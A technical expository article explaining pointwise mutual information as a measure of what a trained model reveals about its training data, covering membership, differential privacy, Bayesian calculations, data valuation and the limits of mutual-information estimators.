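# Pointwise mutual information as a measure of what a trained model reveals about its training data

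## Pointwise mutual information between training data and a trained model

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a quantity from information theory that compares how often two particular things occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Robert Fano introduced it in 1961, and linguists later used it to find words that belong together. The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* defines it, for two words x and y, as the base-2 logarithm of P(x, y) divided by P(x)P(y). A pair of words that occurs eight times as often as it would by chance has a PMI of 3.

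Researchers who study privacy in machine learning apply the same formula to a training dataset and the parameters of the model trained on it (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model behaves). The result is a number of bits, which they usually interpret as how much the model reveals about its training data, or how much it has memorised. How well this interpretation holds depends a good deal on which version of the score they use.

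### Training as a noisy channel

The formula uses probabilities, so it applies only if training has a random outcome, which it usually does. Most training programs start from random parameters and shuffle the records, and some add noise on purpose. Running such a program twice on the same data produces two different models. A dataset d therefore determines a probability distribution over parameters θ, written p(θ | d), rather than a single θ. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, describe a learning algorithm as a channel, like a noisy telephone line. The dataset is the input, the model is the output, and someone who receives the model may try to work out what the dataset was.

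That somebody, the observer, also has to have a view about which datasets could have gone in, and how probable each was. Call this p(d). Averaging p(θ | d) over all of those datasets, each weighted by p(d), gives p(θ), the marginal: the probability of getting these parameters when one doesn't know the data. PMI compares the two:

PMI(d; θ) = log( p(θ | d) / p(θ) )

Bayes' rule turns the ratio around. The products p(θ | d) p(d) and p(d | θ) p(θ) both equal the probability that d and θ occur together, so they equal each other, and dividing through by p(θ) p(d) gives

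p(θ | d) / p(θ) = p(d | θ) / p(d)

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes the two sides as a forward channel from dataset to model and a backward channel from model to dataset. The backward side, which compares the observer's probability for the true dataset before and after seeing the model, is the one that matters for privacy. A PMI of 10 bits means that seeing the model made the true dataset 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. The dataset may still be improbable; for example, a chance of one in a trillion would rise only to about one in a billion.

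When θ is a language model, p(d | θ) is the observer's probability that d was the training set. This is easy to confuse with the probability that the model assigns to the sentences in d. The two differ because a model can give a high probability to an ordinary sentence that never occurred in its training data.

Suppose the dataset is a single yes-or-no answer, with both answers equally likely, and training produces a one-bit model that matches the answer three times in four. The marginal probability of either model is ½. When the model matches, the PMI is log₂(0.75 / 0.5), or about 0.585 bits. When it doesn't, the PMI is log₂(0.25 / 0.5), or −1 bit. A negative score means that seeing the model lowers the probability an observer assigns to the dataset that produced it, and a score of zero means that the model leaves that probability unchanged. Logarithms to base 2 give bits. Natural logarithms,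 which much of the theory uses, give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Averaging the score over all datasets and all models that training could produce gives the mutual information, here 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1, or about 0.19 bits. This average can't be negative, though single scores can. Most of the theory concerns the average. For example, Xu and Raginsky use it to bound how much worse a model does on fresh data than on its training data. But the average is hard to use when you have only one dataset and one trained model, because, as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?*, nobody can measure the entropy (the average uncertainty) of a random variable from a single sample.

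A further difficulty arises when training is deterministic, for example because a programmer has fixed the random seed. Then p(θ | d) is 1, and the PMI is −log p(θ). If no other dataset leads to exactly the same parameters, this equals −log p(d), the whole information content of the dataset, whatever the model does with it. For measurements of unlimited precision, that content is infinite. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, cite an algorithm that outputs the mean of Gaussian data and has unbounded mutual information with that data, though few people would say that a mean memorises anyone's data. Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information*, address the same problem in neural networks by adding hypothetical Gaussian noise to the trained parameters. This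 makes the information finite, but the number of bits then depends on how much noise they add.

### Dataset, record, membership

Three different scores go under much the same name, and they can differ by orders of magnitude for the same model.

The PMI defined so far measures how much the parameters reveal about the whole dataset to an observer who starts with no knowledge of the particular records.

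Conditional PMI concerns one record z, with the rest of the training set held fixed:

PMI(z; θ | rest) = log( p(θ | z, rest) / p(θ | rest) )

The denominator averages over the records that could have been in z's place. This score applies to an observer who has every other record and wants to learn the last one. Harutyunyan and colleagues use the name "conditional point-wise mutual information" for a closely related quantity. They fix the record and the rest of the data but average over all the parameters that training might produce, so their quantity describes a record and a training procedure rather than a single trained model.

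Retraining a large network with every possible replacement for z is infeasible, so people often replace the denominator with the distribution that training on the other records alone would produce. This never lowers the score averaged over the records that z might have been, so it gives an upper bound on that average. The bound may not hold for a particular record. If leaving z out changes nothing, the substitute score is zero. The original score, averaged over training runs, can still be above zero because other records in z's place would have changed the model a great deal.

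The membership score concerns a single fact: whether a given record was in the training set. The observer already knows what the record says. Suppose a fair coin decided whether it went in. The marginal is then an even mixture of two distributions, and for a record that did go in,

PMI(in; θ) = log₂( p(θ | in) / ( ½ p(θ | in) + ½ p(θ | out) ) )

The denominator contains half of the numerator, so the ratio can't exceed 2 and the score can't exceed 1 bit. The same holds for a record that stayed out. This limit comes from the coin's even odds. Farokhi and Kaafar (2020), in *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, write the marginal as such a mixture for any prior probability of membership. If the observer gave the record only a 1% chance of being in, the limit for a member would be log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The score has no lower limit, so a misleading model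 can push it far below zero, although that happens rarely.

The three quantities measure different things, so they can take very different values for the same model. If a dataset holds 100 records, each a random string of ten binary digits, and training copies all of them into the parameters, the whole-dataset PMI is 1,000 bits and the conditional PMI of any one record is 10 bits. The membership score of a record is 0.9986 bits, slightly below 1 because a fresh random string has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching it.

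Steinke and Zakynthinou built their measure on this property of membership. They imagine n pairs of records and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which record goes into training; the other is a "ghost" that exists only in the analysis. They measure how much information the model carries about the coin tosses, given all 2n records. An algorithm that reveals k of its training records and nothing about the others scores k bits, even when the ordinary mutual information is infinite. The measure can't exceed n bits because n fair coin tosses have only n bits of entropy, as *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) points out.

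Scores for single records don't generally add up to the score for the dataset. Suppose two people each contribute one random binary digit, and the model stores only whether the digits differ. The model carries 1 bit about the pair, but nothing about either person to someone who knows neither digit. Someone who knows one digit can work out the other, so the conditional PMI is 1 bit for each person. These sum to 2 bits, although the model holds only 1. If the records are independent and the PMI is not conditioned on the other records, the per-record averages sum to at most the average for the dataset. Morris and colleagues use this to get a lower limit on what a model has memorised. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) also uses this unconditioned version, the mutual information between one training sample and the model. It is a legitimate quantity, but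 in the two-digit example it is zero for each person, even though someone who knows the other person's digit could work out theirs.

### Three choices behind the number

A claim that a model reveals 40 bits is incomplete without a description of what the observer thought possible, what else they knew, and what they could see.

The set of possible datasets determines the marginal. If an observer thinks beforehand that a model's training text is equally likely to be in any of 64 languages, seeing the model write English gives 6 bits of information about the dataset. If only English datasets were possible, it gives none, although nobody's privacy has changed. For this reason, some definitions treat the population as already known. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*, describe an earlier definition of this type, by Brown and colleagues,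 which measures the information between sample and model given the distribution behind the sample. Morris and colleagues do something similar for single models, using a reference model to represent general knowledge of the population. Their example is a training sample that contains a request for 2¹⁰⁰ and the answer. A model that can do arithmetic will produce the answer whether or not it ever saw the question, so the answer shouldn't count as memorised.

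Xu and Raginsky count this dependence as an advantage, because overfitting also depends on where the data come from. It is less desirable for a privacy guarantee, because someone has to choose p(d) and may choose badly. Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi (2026) point out in *Information Leakage Envelopes* that pointwise maximal leakage, the largest PMI that any possible input has with a given output, also depends on both the mechanism and the prior.

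What the observer already knows about the particular records also matters, as an example from Kaplan and colleagues shows. Suppose a dataset has n rows of d random binary digits, the digits of each row are grouped in pairs, and the release states whether the two digits in each pair differ. With 1,000 rows of 100 digits, the release carries 50,000 bits about the data. But each digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 given the release, and no attacker can correctly guess noticeably more than half of any row. If the attacker also has a long list of candidate rows that includes the true ones, and the rows are long enough, checking each candidate against the release identifies the whole dataset almost without error. It is then unclear whether the attacker got the rows from the release or from the list, so Kaplan and colleagues propose counting an attack as reconstruction only if the attacker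 knew little about the reconstructed record beforehand. *Towards Differential Relational Privacy and its use in Question Answering* (2022) handles a similar problem, in which an attacker knows part of a record and wants the rest, by subtracting what the known part reveals without any model.

What a model reveals also depends on the observer's access. Some observers have the parameters, while others can only send queries and read the outputs. Outputs are a function of the parameters, and processing can't create information, so on average outputs reveal no more than the parameters do, as Farokhi and Kaafar note for membership. They may reveal just as much about membership. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) shows that, under a few assumptions about how the parameters are distributed, the best possible membership test uses only the model's loss (its error) on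 the record, which an outsider can often compute. For information about a record more generally, outputs and parameters can differ. Harutyunyan and colleagues report that the information a record gives to the parameters behaves quite differently from the information it gives to the predictions.

The data-processing inequality applies to averages, so the PMI of a single outcome can increase after processing. Saeidian and colleagues analyse a small mechanism with four equally likely secrets and four outputs. When the true secret is the fourth and the output is 3, the PMI is about −0.17 bits. For an observer who learns only that the output was odd, it is +0.26 bits, so this observer assigns the true secret a higher probability than one who sees the exact output. A low PMI computed from a model's parameters therefore does not guarantee a low PMI for its outputs.

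### Memorisation, membership inference and differential privacy

For these scores, memorisation is information that a model holds about particular training records beyond what it has learned about the population they come from. Other definitions are in use, and they don't always agree. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the subject, adopt Vitaly Feldman's definition, which is the expected accuracy on a record when it is in the training set minus the expected accuracy when it isn't. They warn against equating memorisation with overfitting, because memorising rare cases can make a model better on unseen rare cases. Kaplan and colleagues separate extractable memorisation, where an attacker can get the record out of the model, from informational memorisation, where the model carries many bits about the record. Their paired digits show plenty of informational memorisation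 but, for an attacker without a list, no extractable memorisation. Morris and colleagues argue that extraction proves little, because one can coax a language model into producing almost any string. PMI is an informational measure, so a large value doesn't by itself show that anyone could extract the record.

Membership inference tries to decide, from a model and a record, whether the record was in the training set. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* describes it as the standard method for quantifying privacy risk. An attack has a true-positive rate, the share of members it correctly calls members, and a false-positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. Both rates are necessary because an attacker who always answers "member" finds every member but learns nothing. With the 1,000 rows of paired digits, an attacker who answers "member" whenever a row fits the release catches every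 true row and wrongly calls a random row a member less than once in a trillion tries. The release therefore reveals close to the full bit of membership information, even though it hides half of each row. Farokhi and Kaafar observe that attacks work better on records unlike the others, so a small average leak can still leave a few people badly exposed.

Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee about the training algorithm. It requires that for any two datasets that differ in one record, and for any set A of possible outputs, the probability of landing in A under one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, changing one record can make no outcome more than about 2.7 times as likely. Saeidian and colleagues explain that the chance that the log-ratio of the two probabilities exceeds ε can be much larger than δ, so δ is not the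 probability that the guarantee fails, as many people assume. The chance that the log-ratio exceeds 2ε is at most δ / (1 − e^(−ε)). DP needs no p(d), because it compares two datasets with each other, whereas PMI compares one dataset with an average. The two ideas are still close enough that *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (2016) recasts DP as a limit on mutual information. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) says that privacy is usually a guarantee on the algorithm, while memorisation concerns what a trained model has retained. An algorithm without any guarantee may still produce a model that reveals very little about its training data.

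### Other names, and a false friend

Information theorists call pointwise mutual information "information density". Privacy researchers call the ratio inside the logarithm the lift, and *On the Lift, Related Privacy Measures, and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (2023) identifies the logarithm of the lift, or log-lift, with information density. A reader who meets either term can apply everything above after checking which two variables the formula relates.

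That check matters most with pointwise sliced mutual information (PSMI), which also appears in work on memorisation. In *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024) compute PSMI between an example's label and the network's hidden features for that example, which are the internal numbers from which the network makes its prediction. "Sliced" means that they project the features onto random directions and average the result. They stop training early, once the median loss has fallen by 95%, and predict that the finished model will memorise the examples whose PSMI is zero or below. The formula doesn't include the model's parameters, and the scale is reversed, so a low score marks an example whose features don't explain its label and which the network will probably have to memorise.

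## Exact calculation in Bayesian models

For most models, calculating the denominator of PMI requires retraining many times, but Bayesian models are an exception. The statistician starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameters chosen before seeing any data, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of a record for each setting of the parameters. Bayes' rule combines these with the data to give the posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the data. If the statistician then releases a single random draw from the posterior as the trained model, every probability in the PMI formula has a definite expression, and in simple models one can do the whole calculation by hand.

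Hardly anyone trains a large model this way, but because the calculation has no estimation error, it is much easier to see which records get high scores and why.

### One draw from the posterior

Call the record of interest x, the other records "rest", and the released draw θ. Assume, as most Bayesian models do, that the records are independent of one another once θ is fixed. Updating on the rest first and on x second gives

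p(θ | x, rest) = p(x | θ) p(θ | rest) / p(x | rest)

Dividing by p(θ | rest) and taking logarithms gives the conditional PMI:

PMI(x; θ | rest) = log p(x | θ) − log p(x | rest)

The first term is the log-probability that the released model assigns to the record. The second is the log-probability that someone would assign to it after seeing only the other records, averaging over the parameters those records leave plausible. So a record scores highly when the released model predicts it much better than someone could from the other records alone.

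For a posterior draw θ and a single missing record, an observer who holds the rest of the data and sees θ should give the record exactly the probability that the model gives it, although in general the two probabilities differ. Conditional PMI is symmetric in its two arguments, a standard identity that *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) also uses, so the score also equals log p(x | θ, rest) − log p(x | rest). Comparing this with the formula above shows that the two probabilities are equal.

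The denominator is the same here whether we leave x out or average over its possible replacements. By the law of total probability, averaging p(θ | x′, rest) over every replacement x′, weighted by p(x′ | rest), gives p(θ | rest). The match between the two denominators depends on the release being an exact posterior draw and on the observer expecting the missing record to follow the model's prediction from the rest.

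Ordinary training guarantees neither. Suppose a program releases the average of its records plus noise of a fixed size. If it is trained on nine records that average zero, its outputs scatter around zero. If we add a tenth record and average over its possible values, the outputs still scatter around zero, but more widely, because the unknown record shifts the centre each time. An output far from zero is therefore more probable under the second denominator than under the first, so the second gives it a lower score. We have even less reason to expect agreement with neural networks, since adding a record can change the number of training steps and the order of everything that follows.

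### Ten numbers with an unknown average

Suppose each record is one number from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean. The prior for the mean is N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Nine records average 0, which gives a posterior of N(0, 1/10); the prior counts as a tenth record at zero. Adding a real tenth record x moves the posterior to N(x/11, 1/11). Someone who had only the nine would predict that x comes from N(0, 1.1), with a variance of 1 from the scatter of the records and 0.1 from not knowing the mean. Putting these into the formula gives

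PMI(x; θ | rest) = ½ ln 1.1 + x²/2.2 − (x − θ)²/2 nats

A record of x = 5 is an extreme outlier. If the draw is 5/11, the centre of the new posterior, the score is 1.56 bits, so an observer who has the other nine records now considers the true value about 2.9 times as probable as before. If the draw is −0.1, the score is −2.30 bits, and the true value becomes about a fifth as probable as before. With x = 5, about 22% of posterior draws score below zero, and about 3% fall at −0.1 or lower.

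Averaging over the draws leaves a score that depends only on x:

½ (ln 1.1 − 1/11 + 10x²/121) nats

This is 0.063 bits for x = 1 and 1.49 bits for x = 5. Averaging over x as well gives ½ log₂ 1.1, or 0.069 bits. The model therefore reveals more than twenty times as much about the person whose number is 5 as about the average person. Such people barely affect the average, because under the model a value at least that far from zero occurs only about twice in a million records.

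The scores are low because the statistician releases only one posterior draw. If the statistician published the posterior mean instead, anyone with the other nine records could multiply it by 11 and subtract their sum to get x exactly, which makes the score infinite. Publishing several draws reveals an intermediate amount, because averaging them reduces the noise. On average, k independent draws reveal ½ log₂(1 + k/10) bits about the tenth record, or 3.3 bits for a thousand draws. *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling* (2013) shows that, for suitable models, the randomness of a single draw provides a formal privacy guarantee.

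In the same example, one draw reveals ½ log₂ 11, or 1.73 bits, about all ten records together, averaged over the datasets that the prior allows. The average scores for the individual records, each conditional on the other nine, sum to only 0.69 bits. The sum is smaller because the records carry much of the same information, so someone who has nine of them already knows most of what the draw could reveal. When a model stored only whether two binary digits differed, the conditional scores summed to more than the score for both digits together.

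### The same calculation for predictions

Some Bayesian models with many parameters still allow exact calculation. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model of a whole function, and its posterior predictions at any set of inputs follow a normal distribution whose mean and covariance have explicit formulas. In *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023) use these formulas to compare the predictions with and without a given training record. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions. This is again the average conditional PMI, but for an observer who sees the predictions of one posterior draw rather than its parameters.

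A Gaussian process stands in for a neural network. The outputs of a randomly initialised network approach this process as its layers become very wide. In the experiments on images, the leak about a record was greatest when the observer queried that record, and further queries added almost nothing. The choice of activation function, the simple nonlinear function applied inside a network, also affected the leak. Smooth functions such as GeLU leaked more than ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

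Ye and colleagues also found that membership inference attacks that did well against the Gaussian process tended to do well against real networks trained by gradient descent. Training the 4,500 networks for this comparison took 100 GPU hours, while evaluating the formula took 40 GPU minutes. The attack results are good evidence that the calculation can pick out the exposed records in networks of the kind tested, but weaker evidence about the number of bits, because the networks, unlike the Gaussian process, do not sample from a posterior.

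### What data are worth and what they give away

The same quantity appears in work on rewarding people for data. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, consider parties such as hospitals that could pool their records to train a better model. They value a dataset by its information about the true parameters, which is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior. Contributions are usually valued by how much they improve accuracy on a validation set, but the hospitals may treat different patients and never agree on one.

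In the example with ten numbers, this makes the dataset worth ½ log₂ 11, or 1.73 bits, and the tenth record adds 0.069 bits to what the other nine were worth. These are exactly the average leakages from the previous calculation. To see why, imagine that nature draws a true parameter from the prior and then generates the data from it. The statistician sees the data and draws θ from the posterior. Given the data, the true parameter has the posterior as its distribution, since that is what a posterior is, and θ has the same distribution by construction. The pair (data, true parameter) and the pair (data, released draw) therefore have the same joint distribution. Mutual information depends on nothing else, so

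I(data; true parameter) = I(data; released draw)

Sim and colleagues reward parties for the left side, and the right side is how much the release leaks on average. With a correct model and a single posterior draw, a party can't supply more information about the truth without revealing equally more about its data. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) reports a related trade-off in an experiment with three parties. As one party weakened its privacy guarantee, its share of the value rose from the lowest of the three to the highest, though it had less data than one of the others.

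Sim and colleagues divide the total among the parties using the Shapley value, which is the average amount a party adds to the pool over every order in which the parties could join. Each party then receives a model trained on its own data and a noisy version of everyone else's, with more noise for those who contributed less. In one test, three parties each held 250 points from a synthetic function. One party's data covered the whole range of an input, while the other two covered half each. Their Shapley values were 34.6, 29.2 and 30.8. The two halves were worth almost as much as the full range because each was so useful to the other.

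Information about the parameters is an imperfect measure of usefulness. On data about diabetes patients and Californian houses, Sim and colleagues found that a party's predictions got worse in around 15% of cases, even though its model had gained information. They suspect the cause was chance or a poorly chosen model.

The equality between value and leakage is also easy to break:

- It holds for averages only. In the example, the posterior variance depends on the number of records and not on their values, so a tenth record of 1 and a tenth record of 5 add the same 0.069 bits of value. Their average leakages are 0.063 and 1.49 bits.
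- It holds for one draw. Releasing the posterior mean or a thousand draws leaks more, and adding noise to the draw leaks less, but the value of the data stays where it was.
- It requires the model to be right. Suppose the tenth record really comes from a population with a standard deviation of 3, while the statistician still assumes 1. The calculated value is still 0.069 bits. To an observer who knows the true spread, one draw leaks 0.43 bits on average.

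In the last case, the two denominators again give different averages. If the observer keeps p(θ | rest) as the denominator, the average is 0.54 bits rather than 0.43, because the statistician's prediction for the missing record is no longer the right one to average over. Choosing a model that is too narrow for the population therefore badly understates the leakage for the people who are already most exposed.

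Finally, the equality assumes that everyone is honest, as Sim and colleagues state. A buyer who can't see the true parameter might use a posterior draw instead and pay according to how far the data moved the posterior from the prior. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, show that a seller can defeat this scheme by replacing the real dataset with whichever fake one moves the posterior most. In the ten-number example, a seller whose true record is 1 can report 5 and raise the average score from 0.063 to 1.49 bits, because the draw comes from the posterior that the fake record produced and so agrees with that record.

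### Scoring one dataset against another

Chen and colleagues get around this by scoring the dataset D against a second dataset T, which the seller doesn't control. Their score is also a pointwise mutual information, but with a dataset in both places:

PMI(D, T) = log( p(D, T) / ( p(D) p(T) ) )

The probability of an entire dataset is usually intractable, since it involves averaging over all possible parameters. Chen and colleagues found an expression that needs no averaging. For any parameter value η at all,

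PMI(D, T) = log( p(η | D) p(η | T) / ( p(η) p(η | D, T) ) )

The proof takes a few lines. Assume that D and T are independent once the parameters are fixed. Bayes' rule gives

p(η | D, T) = p(D | η) p(T | η) p(η) / p(D, T)

Bayes' rule also gives p(D | η) = p(η | D) p(D) / p(η), and likewise for T. Substituting both,

p(η | D, T) = p(η | D) p(η | T) p(D) p(T) / ( p(η) p(D, T) )

Rearranging puts p(D, T) / ( p(D) p(T) ) on one side and the expression in η on the other. Since the first doesn't contain η, the second must have the same value for every η.

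We can check the expression on the ten numbers. Let D be the nine records that average 0 and let T be the single record 5. The expression gives −6.9 bits at both η = 0 and η = 1. The score is negative because a 5 is much less probable to someone who has seen nine numbers around zero than to someone who has seen nothing.

A draw from the posterior on all ten records leaks an average of 1.49 bits about that same 5. The two numbers measure different things, although both are PMIs from the same model. Chen and colleagues' score shows whether D helps predict T, which makes it a measure of data quality. It does not involve a released model, and a high value does not indicate whether anyone could learn D from one.

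Confusing the two could do some harm. For normal posteriors, the calculation needs only the mean and covariance of the posterior on D, and Chen and colleagues suggest that a provider with privacy concerns could submit these in place of the data. But in the example, releasing the posterior mean fully reveals the tenth record to anyone who has the other nine.

To estimate the quality of a data source, the algorithm takes many pairs of datasets, D and T. For each pair, it fits one Bayesian model to D, one to T and one to both together, evaluates the three posteriors and the prior at some η, and combines them as above. The average over pairs estimates the mutual information between the sources. Chen and colleagues use logistic regression, a simple classifier, on precomputed image features.

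Chen and colleagues tested this on pairs of datasets with up to 100 images each, from two classes. Within a pair, the share of images from the first class in D was correlated with the share in T, and the strength of the correlation set the true mutual information between 0 and 1 bit. They then compared the order of the estimates with the order of the true values. On three image collections, the rank correlation was 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. The rank correlation was 0.28 to 0.35 for MINE, a widely used neural estimator, and 0.63 to 0.77 for LMI, which compresses the data first. Direct averaging over sampled parameters reached 0.61 on one collection and failed on the others, because the probabilities were too close to zero for the computer to handle.

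These results are strong for ranking, but the rank correlation would be just as high if every estimate were ten times too large. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute values are highly sensitive to the prior. In their experiments on coloured digits, removing mislabelled images raised the score by 6.5 under one prior and by 13.6 under another. Discarding images merely to match the background colours of the test set lowered it by 5.3 and 14.0 respectively. Test accuracy rose in all four cases, so the score distinguished the useful change from the cosmetic one and accuracy did not. However, neither 6.5 nor 13.6 should be read as an amount of information. The method can also fail when the datasets are too small to train a model, or so large that D and T share records, which violates the independence assumption.

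### Approximate posteriors

For most models beyond the simplest, including logistic regression and neural networks, the posterior has no usable formula, so people approximate it. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable parameters and centers a normal distribution on them, with a spread that matches the curvature of the posterior at its peak. Variational methods choose a family of manageable distributions and look for the one closest to the posterior.

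The effect of an approximate posterior on the score depends on where the approximation enters. If the statistician releases a draw from the approximation, the approximation determines the leak, so its densities belong in the numerator and the denominator. The shortcut log p(x | θ) − log p(x | rest) no longer applies, and leaving a record out may give a different result from averaging over it. Variational approximations, for example, are often too narrow. If the one in the ten-number example had the right centre but half the right variance, a single draw would leak 0.13 bits about the tenth record on average, while a calculation that assumed an exact posterior would still give 0.069.

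Some statisticians instead draw samples by running a random process that gradually approaches the posterior and stopping it after a finite time. The output has no simple density, so *Differentially Private Statistical Inference through β-Divergence One Posterior Sampling* (2023) measures leakage from these samplers by running membership inference attacks on single draws.

Someone who uses the approximation only to estimate the score can check it by fitting the three approximate posteriors separately and trying several values of η. Chen and colleagues' identity gives the same answer at every η when the posteriors are exact, so answers that differ by many bits indicate a poor approximation. The check doesn't work with the shortcut for normal distributions, which calculates the third posterior from the other two and so makes the answers agree at every η, however bad the approximation is.

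These calculations do not scale easily to models with billions of parameters, because a covariance matrix would have more entries than any computer could store. Some researchers instead estimate the score from gradients recorded during training.

### Estimators that assume no model

It is tempting to skip the Bayesian machinery and apply a general-purpose estimator of mutual information, which needs only samples of the two quantities. MINE is the best-known example. It trains a neural network to give high numbers to true pairs, such as a dataset and the model trained on it, and low numbers to shuffled pairs. If T is the number that the network assigns, MINE maximises

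average of T over true pairs − log( average of e^T over shuffled pairs )

When the averages are exact, this quantity can't exceed the mutual information, and it equals the mutual information when T is the PMI of each pair, up to a constant.

The second average is hard to estimate because the exponential makes a few rare shuffled pairs dominate it, and a sample of ordinary size probably contains none of them. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proves that even with a perfect network, the variance of the estimate is at least about (e^I − 1)/n for large n, where I is the true mutual information in nats and n is the number of shuffled pairs. Keeping the variance down to 1 takes at least about 22,000 pairs when I is 10 nats and nearly 500 million when it is 20. InfoNCE, a related estimator, has a lower variance but cannot return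 more than ln n.

A better estimator of the same kind wouldn't fix this. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound that is correct 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. With at least 96% probability, the bound it returns is no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats.

This limit is severe for trained models, because each sample consists of a dataset and a model trained on it. A million training runs could certify at most 47 bits. Certifying the 1,000 bits in a model that had copied 100 random ten-digit records would take about 10¹⁴⁹ runs. The Bayesian calculation avoids the limit by assuming a distribution for the data, so its result is only as trustworthy as that assumption.

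In Chen and colleagues' comparison with MINE, their estimator was given the form of the model that links images to labels, whereas MINE had to learn the dependence from 2,000 pairs of datasets. They also argue that their method needs fewer samples in theory, citing a guarantee for MINE from the original MINE paper. McAllester and Stratos had found an error in the proof of that guarantee, and the corrected bound on the sample size grows exponentially with the range of the network's output. The correction weakens MINE's guarantee, so it does not undermine Chen and colleagues' conclusion, but their own guarantee assumes accurate posterior probabilities.

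McAllester and Stratos's theorem rules out guarantees, but an estimator without one may still be accurate. They propose one that subtracts one estimated entropy from another. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared several families of estimators on problems with known answers and found no overall winner. MINE and its relatives worked well with small samples when the mutual information was low but couldn't estimate high values. Methods based on distances between neighbouring samples beat them in low dimensions but became impractical in high dimensions. Estimators based on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, did best when the mutual information was high, but they needed the most samples and tended to overestimate when they had too few.

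Many estimators also fail basic consistency tests. Song and Ermon tested whether estimates go to zero for independent variables, never increase when the data are processed, and double when one adds an independent copy of the same problem. No estimator they tried passed all three tests on images. *MIST* (2025), which trains a network to estimate mutual information directly from a set of samples, still fails the processing and doubling tests. Doubling matters here because a claim that one model has memorised twice as much as another assumes that estimates scale this way.

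*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) gives more reason for optimism, showing that neural estimators can be reliable when a few hidden variables account for the dependence, even if the data have many dimensions. A model that has learned one average from ten numbers meets this condition. A language model that has stored thousands of unrelated telephone numbers probably doesn't, because no short summary covers them all.

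## Mathematical results on what a number of bits lets an attacker infer

A number of bits, whether exact or estimated, matters for privacy only because of what an attacker can do with it. Ten bits make a candidate record 1,024 times as probable, so a chance of one in a million becomes about one in a thousand. No probability can exceed 1, so a record that starts at one in a million can't score more than about 20 bits.

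The attacker doesn't know which candidate is true and can only guess the one that looks most probable after seeing the model. A true record with a probability of one in a thousand may still rank behind hundreds of false ones. If it had started at one in 2,000, ten bits would have raised it to 51% and made it the best guess.

### A limit on average guessing success

Robert Fano, who introduced PMI, also gave his name to an inequality that limits how often an attacker can guess right. Suppose the record is equally likely to be any of M candidates, and the attacker sees the model and guesses once. If I is the mutual information in bits between record and model, then

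chance of a correct guess ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ M

The proof works by counting the bits of information the attacker lacks about the record. This number is log₂ M before the attacker sees the model and log₂ M − I on average afterwards. Telling the attacker whether the guess was right supplies at most 1 bit. If the guess was right, the attacker then knows the record, and if it was wrong, the attacker still lacks at most log₂ M bits. So log₂ M − I is at most 1 plus log₂ M times the probability of a wrong guess, and rearranging gives the inequality.

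The result holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how training works, but it requires the candidates to be equally likely beforehand. If one candidate starts with a 90% chance, an attacker who guesses it will be right 90% of the time even if the model reveals nothing.

The limit is also loose. With about a million candidates (M = 2²⁰) and 1 bit of mutual information, it allows a success rate of 10%, although a model that stored one binary digit of the record would only raise the chance from one in a million to two in a million. Even at zero bits it allows 5%. The limit is this loose because it counts whether the guess is right as a full bit of information, when a guess that is nearly always wrong yields much less. A sharper version of the inequality uses the actual amount.

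### Why the average can mislead

Suppose a system holds a 20-bit secret, with all values equally likely, and publishes it one time in a thousand. Otherwise it publishes nothing. The mutual information, which is the average PMI, is 20/1000, or 0.02 bits. The sharper version of Fano's inequality then limits the attacker's success rate to about 0.2%. The actual rate is 0.1%, so the mutual information is a reasonable guide to average success. But whenever the system publishes the secret, the PMI is 20 bits and the attacker knows the secret. A hospital that ran this system on a million patients would reveal the full secrets of about a thousand of them, even though the average is only 0.02 bits per patient.

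*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) traces the problem to the original purpose of mutual information. Shannon's theory of noisy channels describes the limit in which a channel is used many times, but an attacker usually sees one or a few outputs.

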